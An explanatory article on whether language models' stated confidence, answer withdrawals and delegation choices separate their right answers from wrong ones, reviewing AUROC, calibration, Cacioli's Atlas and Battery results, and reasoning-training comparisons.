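# Do language models' confidence reports track their own errors, and what does reasoning training do to them?

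## What does it mean for a model's confidence to track its errors?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. One way to look for the wrong ones is to ask the model how sure it is. The model may reply with a number or a word, or it may choose whether to keep or retract an answer. Any such response is a confidence report. Psychologists have studied these reports in people for decades. Researchers who study them in language models want to know whether they differ between right and wrong answers. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and a newer question is whether that training increases, reduces or reverses the difference.

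Confidence reports can help someone decide which answers to check only if confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule of accepting every answer with a probability of at least 0.90 and leaving the rest for a specialist. One system they tested, Jev, returns a probability for each option and writes no text. On 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, Jev got 160 right. The rule accepted 130 of its answers, of which 98.5% were correct, so the 42 left for the specialist contained 10 of Jev's 12 errors. On 52 harder diagnostic cases, where Jev was right half the time, the rule accepted only 13 answers, two of which were wrong. If Jev had given every answer the same probability, the rule would have accepted all of them or none.

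### Calibration and discrimination

People may call a model's confidence "good" because it is well calibrated or because it discriminates well. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, item by item.

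A model that says 80% after every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For this model it is zero. But if the model gives 100 answers, its confidence reports don't help a reader find the 20 errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that calibration is not enough for removing a model's errors, which requires discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

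Conversely, confidence can identify errors perfectly even when the numbers are terrible as probabilities. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes a hypothetical person who gives a confidence of 0.41 to every right answer and 0.40 to every wrong one. A cut-off between the two values catches every error and no right answers.

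The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The model that always reports 80% ties on every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The confidence values that models report are often badly scaled even where their order is informative. AUROC depends only on the order, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it instead of calibration measures.

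Even with a respectable AUROC, filtering out errors by confidence can mean discarding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers, a user would also have to discard 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact losses depend on the distribution of confidence they simulated, but Yona and colleagues put most published AUROCs for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85.

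### Ways of asking

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence stated as a number or in words such as "probably" is called verbal confidence. A number allows fine distinctions, but a user who wants to act on it still has to choose a cut-off.

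Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, also built a test that requires models to make decisions, described in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026). In the main part, a model commits to an answer (say, which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100) and then faces two questions. One is "KEEP or WITHDRAW this answer?" The other is whether to bet that the answer is correct. A model can withdraw an answer and still bet on it.

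Abstaining differs from withdrawing an answer because the model does it before answering. In another part of the same test, the model could answer directly for full credit if right and none if wrong, ask for a hint at half credit, or decline for a quarter. Declining therefore scores better on average than answering directly only when the chance of being right is below one in four. Abstention is limited as evidence because a model that declines gives no answer to mark, so we can't tell whether it would have been right. The keep-or-withdraw probe avoids this by making the model answer first.

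Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and log-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that, averaged over five models, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence expressed in words on every dataset. Where that happens, the model's computation contains information about correctness that is missing from its stated confidence. Log-probability confidence is therefore a useful standard for judging confidence reports, but users of commercial models often lack access to the token probabilities.

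How well a model's confidence tracks its errors also depends on when the model is asked for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence requested before a model solves a problem with confidence requested afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, asking afterwards raised the AUROC from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791. The gains on factual recall were modest.

Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw probe adapts for language models a design that Koriat and Goldsmith used to study human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, had distinguished an object level, which does the remembering, from a meta-level, which maintains a model of it. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and control carries instructions back. They treated people's reports about their own memory as data whose distortions researchers should measure. Koriat and Goldsmith studied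 monitoring and control together in 71 students at the University of Haifa. The students first had to answer 60 general-knowledge questions, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test with permission to skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other. Among students who had to produce their own answers, 47% of the forced answers were right. Of the answers they chose to give the second time, 76% were right under the mild penalty and 88% under the harsh one, but right answers as a share of all questions fell to about 38%. Koriat and Goldsmith proposed that people volunteer an answer when they estimate that its chance of being right exceeds a criterion set by the payoffs.

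### Four models with the same accuracy

Suppose four models each answer 100 questions, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. After every answer, the model gets a probe in which it can keep or withdraw that answer. The withdrawal difference is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right answers.

| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn (of 20) | Right answers withdrawn (of 80) | Withdrawal difference | AUROC | Answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
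|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | +0.50 | 0.75 | 80 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 80% |
| C | 2 | 40 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 58 | 69% |
| D | 19 | 76 | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 80% |

Model A withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, hence the difference of 0.50. To get its AUROC, count pairs. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 72 × 12 = 864 pairs the model kept the right answer and withdrew the wrong one. In 672 pairs it treated both alike (576 with both kept, 96 with both withdrawn), and these count half. That makes 864 + 336 = 1,200, and 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75. With a two-way choice there is a shortcut, equivalent to a formula given by Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*:

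AUROC = (1 + withdrawal difference) / 2

So for a keep-or-withdraw probe the two measures carry the same information on different scales.

Model A is the useful one. For a reader who relies only on its kept answers, the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the reader loses eight correct answers.

Model B shows blanket confidence: it keeps everything, right or wrong. Its signal is flat, and the probe has added nothing.

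Model C has an inverted signal, meaning that it is more confident on wrong answers than on right ones, and a reader who trusts the signal ends up worse off than one who ignores it. The signal is still informative. Of the 42 answers C withdrew, 40 were right, so someone who knew about the inversion could do very well by reading the signal backwards. They would first have to test the model on questions with known answers, which few users will have done. In April 2026 Cacioli reported an inverted signal in a real model, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but he withdrew the claim in November because the scoring had counted questions that R1 declined to answer as confident errors.

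Model D shows blanket withdrawal: it withdraws 95% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. It has the same withdrawal difference and AUROC as B, and the same share of its kept answers are right. But the two models differ greatly in use, since B leaves 20 errors unmarked and D withdraws 76 correct answers. A model that flipped a coin after each answer would also have an AUROC of about 0.5. Cacioli argues that these failures call for different remedies, such as a question that leaves more room for doubt, a different threshold, or giving up on the signal, and that readers can't tell from a single summary number which remedy applies. They can tell if the two withdrawal rates are reported side by side.

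Koriat and Goldsmith's account suggests how a model like D could arise. Whether to withdraw an answer depends on an estimate of the chance that it is right and a criterion for how high that chance must be. With one shekel to win and one to lose, answering gains money on average when the chance of being right is above 50%; with ten to lose, the chance must be above 91%. Cacioli's sample questions to models mention no stakes, so we don't know what criterion the models apply. Model D might rank its answers well but apply an extreme criterion, in which case asking for a number could reveal a difference that the keep-or-withdraw probe hid. Or it might have no usable estimate at all, and we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

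Models with the same respectable score can also behave very differently. Suppose one model withdraws 10 of its 20 wrong answers and none of its 80 right ones, while another withdraws all 20 wrong answers and 40 of the 80 right ones. Both have a withdrawal difference of +0.50, the same as A. The first model leaves a user with 90 answers, 89% of them right, and the second leaves 40, all of them right. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does.

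### Accurate models leave few errors to measure

Estimating any of these quantities requires wrong answers, and good models produce few. Model A's 10% withdrawal rate on right answers is based on 80 cases, with a standard 95% interval of about 5% to 19%. Its 60% rate on wrong answers is based on 20 cases, with an interval of about 39% to 78%.

When a model makes almost no errors, we can't measure how well its confidence tracks them. In the rheumatology study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of the 172 examination questions correctly in each language. With one error per language, the withdrawal rate on wrong answers could only be 0% or 100%. Several of the other models also disagreed with the official key on that question, so GPT-6 Sol's answer may not be a clear error.

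Dividing a large test by subject can again leave too few errors to measure AUROC precisely. Cacioli split each model's MMLU results in the Atlas into six groups of subjects and found a median of 20 errors per model-group pair. The AUROC intervals were typically about 0.20 wide, enough to include both a mediocre signal and a good one. GLM-5's AUROC of 0.818 in the humanities was based on three errors. More questions help only by producing more errors, and some verdicts require at least 35 errors.

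### Reasoning models and three kinds of comparison

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of tokens and may include false starts, checks and revisions. Developers train models to produce useful traces largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. If the final answer passes, the model receives a reward, and training makes similar outputs more probable. In the basic form of RLVR, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no reward for reporting its confidence accurately.

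To say that "reasoning" improves or damages confidence is ambiguous, because researchers compare at least three different things.

Some models let the user switch thinking on or off. Madrid-García and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol both ways, and it got 40 of the 52 diagnostic cases right with medium reasoning and 39 with none. This kind of comparison uses the same trained model and changes only whether it writes a trace. If the model's confidence reports improve with thinking on, the improvement comes from the trace, including any effect the trace has on the answers. The comparison can't show what reasoning training did to the model, because the model has had that training in both settings.

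Comparing two models trained from the same base gives some evidence about the effects of reasoning training, but doesn't isolate them. Alibaba offers Qwen3 Next 80B in an Instruct version and a Thinking version. The Thinking version has had reasoning training and also writes a trace when it answers, so a difference between the two could come from either. DeepSeek's V3.2 and R1 are less closely matched, and Cacioli cautions that they differ in more than reasoning training. A clean test would ask one model the same questions in the same way immediately before and after RLVR, with nothing else changed.

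A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model may use in its trace. Varying the budget shows whether more thinking keeps helping, stops making a difference past some point, or starts to do harm. An on-off comparison can't show this because it has only two settings.

These designs can give opposite results without contradiction. For example, RLVR might flatten a model's confidence reports overall, even if the trained model's reports are still better with a reasoning trace than without one.

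Thinking complicates all three because it tends to change which answers are wrong, and that alone can move an AUROC. Cacioli examined this in the Atlas for successive generations of models. Between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The older model had given 321 wrong answers with a confidence of 70 or more. The newer one got 82.6% of those questions right, and its confidence was less than three points lower on the ones it still missed, so most of the gain came from correcting confident errors. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, but the newer model corrected only 35% of the confident errors and was about eight points less confident on the rest. Neither pair tests reasoning training. But a reasoning model may likewise have a higher AUROC than its sibling because it corrects confident errors or because it is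 less confident in the errors that remain. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the questions both models got wrong.

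## Do stated confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

For most of the models that researchers tested in 2026, stated confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The scores cluster so close to 100 that a cut-off at 50, the midpoint, misses nearly every error.

Some of the best-known early evidence comes from log-probability confidence rather than stated scores. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, asked whether each answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability the model assigned to option A. With their largest models, of 52 billion parameters, answers that got more than 50% were far more likely to be right than the models' answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities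 were poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to state a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and set the idea aside.

Users of commercial chat models often can't see token probabilities, so Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models to state their confidence as a number. They tested five models on eight datasets, from school arithmetic to professional law. Most of the stated scores were between 80 and 100, typically in multiples of five. Average AUROC across the datasets ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above chance, to 0.627 for GPT-4.

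GPT-4's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how calibration can improve while discrimination disappears. With a plain prompt, its AUROC was 0.81. When Xiong and colleagues told it to work step by step, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its AUROC must have been 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence. A model's behaviour can contain information about its errors even when its stated confidence is a weak guide to them. For GPT-3.5 on the same problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548. Sampling five answers and counting how often they agreed raised it to 0.927.

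Later work found that newer models' confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, though the scores still cluster close together. Kumaran (2026) also argues, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, that stated scores and token probabilities are not interchangeable.

### Thirty-three models on one test

The Metacognitive Profile Atlas provides the broadest evidence on recent models. Cacioli tested 33 models from seven families in March and April 2026, giving each up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. Each question was asked in a new conversation. The prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain") and did not ask for reasoning. Timeouts cut twelve runs short, and Cacioli dropped 985 confidence values, nearly all for one model, that his software had filled in when it couldn't find a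 number in the response. That left 46,157 scored answers.

AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a mean of 0.697. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence score of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. It got 61% of the questions wrong, which provided enough errors to test whether its scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC interval of 0.487 to 0.508 suggests they did so at most slightly better than chance.

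| Family | Models | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708–0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716–0.769 |
| Zhipu | 1 | 0.697 | – |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582–0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623–0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621–0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498–0.771 |

Some families vary a lot internally. Four of the five Gemma models score below 0.57 and the newest, Gemma 4 31B, reaches 0.771.

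Accuracy doesn't account for all of these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both got 95.1% of the questions right, but their AUROCs were 0.806 and 0.731. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right about 90% of the time and OpenAI's small open-weight model, GPT-oss-20B, about 88%, but the smaller model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better (an AUROC of 0.793 against 0.649).

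The overall AUROCs are fairly reproducible. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' AUROCs on one half correlated at 0.87 with those on the other. Twenty of the models also answered a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, only 71 of which were in the Atlas, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.88. These correlations support broad comparisons, such as Claude models against Gemma 3, but not ranking models whose AUROCs are a few hundredths apart. Zhipu's GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart, and got nearly the same ones right each time. Its AUROC still moved from 0.697 to 0.759, because it made only 35 errors in one run and 38 in the other.

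### Subjects where confidence works better

Averaged over all 33 models, confidence scores best separated right answers from wrong ones in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (AUROC 0.750). Factual recall (0.703), social and moral questions (0.697) and the humanities (0.688) came next, followed by natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655).

Cacioli treats the top and bottom of this ordering as the Atlas's reliable finding. In 500 random redraws of the questions, applied subjects always came first, while formal reasoning landed in the bottom two 93% of the time and natural science 92%. After correction for multiple comparisons, applied subjects were significantly ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other two groups differed significantly. Models were least accurate on the applied questions (82.8% right on average) and most accurate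 on the humanities (92.2%), so the ordering doesn't simply reflect how easy the subjects are.

The reason for this is unclear. Cacioli suggests that an applied question often depends on one retrieved fact, and whether the model has that fact may leave a clear internal trace, whereas in formal reasoning a series of plausible steps can end at a wrong answer. This is a guess, because he didn't examine the models' internal states. "Applied subjects" may also not be a natural category, since across models, AUROCs for two subjects in the same group were no more closely correlated than those for subjects in different groups. When he ranked individual subjects instead of groups, the advantage of the applied ones was no longer statistically significant. The ordering also comes from one benchmark and one prompt.

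He labels most of the finer detail exploratory, including each model's pattern of strengths across the six groups, the similarity of patterns within a family, and the comparisons of successive generations. Individual models' patterns barely repeated across the two halves of the questions, with a median correlation of only 0.16 between a model's six AUROCs on one half and its six on the other. The similarity within families was significant overall, but after correction Anthropic's was the only family where it was significant on its own.

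Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, slightly below chance, on natural science. The two intervals don't overlap, and Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise. But the science interval, 0.470 to 0.497, may be too narrow because it is based on only seven errors.

We would expect an interval that narrow if nearly all seven errors had the same top score, because resampling can't produce variation that the sample lacks. If one science error in five normally got a lower score, all seven would still get the top score about 21% of the time.

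### Two ways for an AUROC to rise

A newer model's AUROC can rise because the model corrects errors or because it expresses more doubt, and the difference matters most when it answers new questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states a confidence of either 95 or 60 for each. The table compares it with two possible successors.

| Model | Right answers at 95 | Right answers at 60 | Wrong answers at 95 | Wrong answers at 60 | AUROC |
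|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.625 |
| Successor that corrects eight confident errors | 68 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.803 |
| Successor that doubts eight confident errors | 60 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.825 |

The two successors have similar AUROCs, and each makes two errors among the answers it gives at 95 confidence. But the one that corrects its errors hasn't become any better at lowering its confidence when it is wrong. On harder questions, where it makes new mistakes, it may be as confidently wrong as the original.

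The Atlas has a real example of each. Gemma 4 31B mainly corrected its predecessor's confident errors, while Claude Opus 4.5 mainly became less sure of them. Another test is how confident a newer model is on questions that it gets wrong but its predecessor got right. Gemma 4 had 32 of these, with an average confidence of 90.8. Claude Opus 4.7 had 31 relative to Opus 4.1 and was less confident on them, with an average of 71.5.

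The fall of about eight points in Claude's confidence on its errors, from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, is hard to explain by selection alone. Cacioli selected questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again even if nothing has changed. But when he applied the same selection to Opus 4.5 and 4.7, confidence on the remaining errors rose by 0.2 points.

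### Scores near the top of the scale

Gemma 4's stated confidence averaged 97.2 on the errors it had corrected and 90.8 on its new ones. The gap is informative, but both averages are in the top tenth of the scale. Such high scores are typical. Cacioli found that the median Atlas model reported confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions.

Crowding confidence scores together does not lower AUROC if their order is preserved, because a right answer at 97 and a wrong one at 91 count the same as 97 and 20. But crowding makes it harder for a user to choose a cut-off. Cacioli tested several cut-offs with a screen that passes a signal only if wrong answers fall below the cut-off measurably more often than right ones. A signal fails outright if, for example, at least 95% of errors stay above the cut-off and there are enough errors to be sure of it.

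With the cut-off at 50% confidence, 24 of the 33 models failed because almost none of their answers fell below it. Between 90% and 95%, where the models' answers fell on both sides of the cut-off, 28 or 29 passed. At 100% the results reversed again because most right answers fell below the cut-off.

Splitting each model's scores at its own median doesn't avoid the problem when many answers share the median score. When those ties were counted as high, 31 of the 33 models passed, but counting them as low made 28 fail.

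A model can also pass with scores that barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut-off of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, whose interval includes chance. Trying six cut-offs and keeping the best result makes a worthless signal more likely to pass, so Cacioli recommends choosing one in advance, ideally the cut-off that the finished system will use.

Crowded scores also often take very few distinct values. In Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé's *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different scores on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, and more than half of its answers were scored at exactly 95%. Raising the cut-off from just below 95% to just above it would reject all of those answers at once, with no setting in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues also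 found that sparse scores can change how confidence methods rank against each other. On one common measure, which plots accuracy as a user rejects more answers, the ranking changed dramatically depending on how the evaluator filled in the gaps between the few available points.

### What a different prompt can change

Rewording the request might spread out scores that crowd at the top. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Tsai and Yamada tested 17 prompting methods on 11 models and 10 datasets. Cacioli has reanalysed their answer-by-answer data. The models are older than those in the Atlas and include GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

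With the basic prompt, AUROC averaged 0.607 across the 110 combinations of model and dataset, and ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. Of these combinations, 94 failed the screen at a cut-off of 50. About half passed at cut-offs between 90 and 95, a much lower share than in the Atlas. Qwen1.5-7B-chat used at most six different confidence values on any dataset, and its AUROC averaged 0.501.

The prompt made a large difference. With the cut-off at 90, the share of combinations that failed was 19% under the best of the 17 methods and 60% under the worst. Cacioli concludes that prompting matters as much as the choice of model. But the failure rate alone can't show whether a prompt made the scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because a prompt can also change the rate just by lowering all the scores so that more fall below 90.

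Xiong and colleagues measured both calibration and discrimination, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including one that asked for several guesses with a probability for each and one that showed the model its answer again in a separate conversation. The better prompts reduced calibration error considerably, but discrimination improved only modestly and stayed close to chance on average. No prompt was best on every dataset. At least for models of that generation, it seems easier to shift the scores than to make them more informative.

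### Small open models

Confidence scores crowd near the top of the scale most severely in small models. In a pre-registered study, seven instruction-tuned open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions from TriviaQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of their scores were at the ceiling. When the models had to choose from ten confidence categories instead of giving a number, six of the seven fell below 5% accuracy on the questions, apparently because they could no longer manage the task and the answer format together.

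Token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in the stated scores. But those scores hardly varied, so there was little variation to explain, and the result is weak evidence of a gap between what the models compute and what they state. According to the study, the models may still represent uncertainty internally.

All seven models also failed a validity screen, but this result needs rechecking. The study relied on early papers about the screen, and Cacioli replaced those papers in November 2026 after finding errors. The early rules split scores at 50 or at the median, and neither split is informative when scores are this tightly clustered. The ceiling rate is a simple count that doesn't depend on the screen.

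An eighth model in the study was reasoning-distilled, meaning its developers had trained it on another model's reasoning traces. Its confidence tended to be lower when its own trace was longer, with a partial correlation of −0.36. Longer traces might reflect harder questions, in which case lower confidence would be appropriate, or length might lower confidence whether or not the answer is right. We can't tell which from this correlation, because it relates confidence to length and not to correctness.

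## Do models withdraw the answers they got wrong?

Most models withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still keep most of their errors. In a keep-or-withdraw probe, the model itself decides whether to keep each answer, so nobody has to pick a cut-off on a confidence scale where nearly every answer gets 90 or more. We can then count how often the model keeps right answers and withdraws wrong ones.

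### Twenty models and 452 two-choice questions

For the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions in six tracks. In five of the tracks, each question has two answers to choose from. These tracks ask models to generalise from invented words, judge claims, work out what people mean or believe, interpret ambiguous passages and compare numbers. One sample question introduces a "fep" that is star-shaped, yellow and bumpy. The model must say which is more likely to be another fep, an object with the same shape but a different colour and texture, or a circular one with the same colour and texture. It then chooses KEEP or WITHDRAW for its answer, and BET or NO BET. Each model received each question once, with no memory of the other questions.

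The sixth track asked for free-text answers, and Cacioli has since dropped its 72 questions from his main analysis. The grading software only compared strings of characters. It rejected (1+√5)/2 where the key was "golden ratio", and it accepted 2.7141 where the key was 2.7183. Cacioli rechecked the 168 answers marked wrong in this track, allowing only for differences in notation, and found that 83 were right. The models had kept 80 of those 83, so the faulty grading overstated how often they kept wrong answers. The same track contains the 71 declined questions behind the false claim about DeepSeek-R1. The other 452 questions have fixed keys, but the published data leave out the models' responses to them, so outsiders can't check that grading.

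On the 452 questions, 15 of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones, meaning that the 95% interval for the withdrawal difference was entirely above zero. No model measurably did the reverse. Two of the five models whose intervals included zero are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, while Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept nearly all of its own. The table shows the other three models and six of the 15 with intervals above zero.

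| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Withdrawal difference | Correlation | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 47 (60%) | 19% | +0.40 | 0.290 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 13% | +0.27 | 0.185 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36 of 65 (55%) | 29% | +0.26 | 0.198 | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1% | +0.19 | 0.322 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 28 (14%) | 3% | +0.12 | 0.157 | Yes |
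| GPT-5.4 nano | 42 of 87 (48%) | 38% | +0.11 | 0.084 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0% | +0.10 | 0.307 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3% | +0.06 | 0.078 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 (4%) | 4% | 0.00 | 0.002 | No |

Among the 15 models that passed, the correlation between an answer being wrong and the model withdrawing it was weak, ranging from 0.104 (Gemma 3 1B) to 0.322 (GLM-5). The correlation would be 1 for a model that withdrew all of its errors and nothing else. Thirteen of the 15 kept more than half of their errors.

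A user could catch fewer errors with a model that has a higher correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers. All three were wrong, which gives it a correlation of 0.307, but it kept its other 27 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew 28 errors, but its correlation is slightly lower because it also withdrew many right answers.

The 15 passes are unlikely to be luck. When Cacioli simulated models that withdrew answers at random, only 2% to 4% of them passed, so we'd expect about one pass among 20 models. The verdicts on individual models are much less reliable. He redrew random halves of the questions 1,000 times, and only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. He also settled several of the rules, including the one that defines a pass, after seeing these data, and nobody has yet repeated the test on new questions.

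Combining the bets with the withdrawals gives four levels of confidence. On this scale, the 15 models that passed had an average AUROC of 0.644. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92.9% of the questions right overall and 96.9% of the half it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was barely higher on its most confident half, at 95.0% compared with 94.7% overall.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Opus 4.6

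Haiku and Opus come from the same developer but behave very differently on this test. Haiku got 405 of the 452 questions right, kept 40% of its wrong answers and withdrew 19% of its right ones. Opus got 424 right, kept 86% of its wrong answers and withdrew 3% of its right ones.

If a user discards every withdrawn answer, Haiku has 346 answers left, of which 327 are right, and Opus has 437, of which 413 are right. Both models are then right 94.5% of the time. Haiku's withdrawals bring its reliability up to that of Opus, but they also remove 78 right answers, compared with 11 for Opus. A user who can't check answers is therefore better off with Opus.

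If someone can check and correct the withdrawn answers, Haiku looks better than Opus. Haiku's 106 withdrawn answers include 28 of its 47 errors, so 19 errors remain. Opus's 15 withdrawn answers include four of its 28 errors, so 24 remain. Checking 106 of Haiku's answers at random would find only about 11 errors.

But in that comparison, the reviewer checks seven times as many answers from Haiku as from Opus. If they also checked 106 of Opus's answers, the 15 it withdrew and 91 others chosen at random, we'd expect them to find about nine errors and leave about 19 undetected, the same as with Haiku. So Haiku's withdrawals roughly make up for its extra mistakes when a reviewer can check a quarter of the answers. They are most useful in a system that already uses a smaller model and needs to decide which answers to pass on to a person or a stronger model. Opus withdraws answers too rarely to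 help much with that decision. The Opus figures depend on four withdrawn errors, so they would change considerably if Opus had decided differently on a few answers.

### Games that don't ask for a confidence report

In the battery, the model still has to comment on its own answer. Language models are trained on many human expressions of doubt, so a model could produce a plausible one without using any information about its own state. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem with two games adapted from animal research, where experimenters may let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure.

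In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Ackerman first tested each model on all the questions to find out which ones it could answer. The game prompt then showed the results of 50 earlier questions, with feedback on the teammate's answers as evidence of the teammate's ability. The model never rated its confidence on the new questions, but to play well it had to delegate the ones it was likely to get wrong.

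A model could also do this by noticing that a question looks hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship left after removing what other variables can predict. Those variables included the subject, the question's length, human ratings of difficulty where they existed and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

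Across 17 models and four sets of science and general-knowledge questions, the partial correlation between getting a question wrong in the first test and delegating it never exceeded about 0.3. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but few models had significant correlations on all four sets. Correctness may be too strict a standard, because even the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately (AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.75). Ackerman also correlated delegation with the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when a model spreads them across several options. The highest of these partial correlations was nearly 0.5. So delegation tracked the models' uncertainty somewhat more closely than it tracked their errors.

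Surface difficulty, as Ackerman measured it, can't explain these figures because he had already removed its effect. But it did explain much of the models' behavior, and the surface cues were often related to delegation as strongly as correctness or entropy were, sometimes more strongly. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, the models delegated more of the questions they were better at, or fewer of those they were worse at. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

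Among models dating from February 2024 to August 2025, newer ones tended to do better. The trend was significant on three of the four question sets and just missed significance on the fourth, but two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did worse than the trend would suggest. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

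In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one without showing it the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to predict the answer it would give and avoid it. Changing the prompt can alter an answer by itself, so in a control he told the model that its response had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase.

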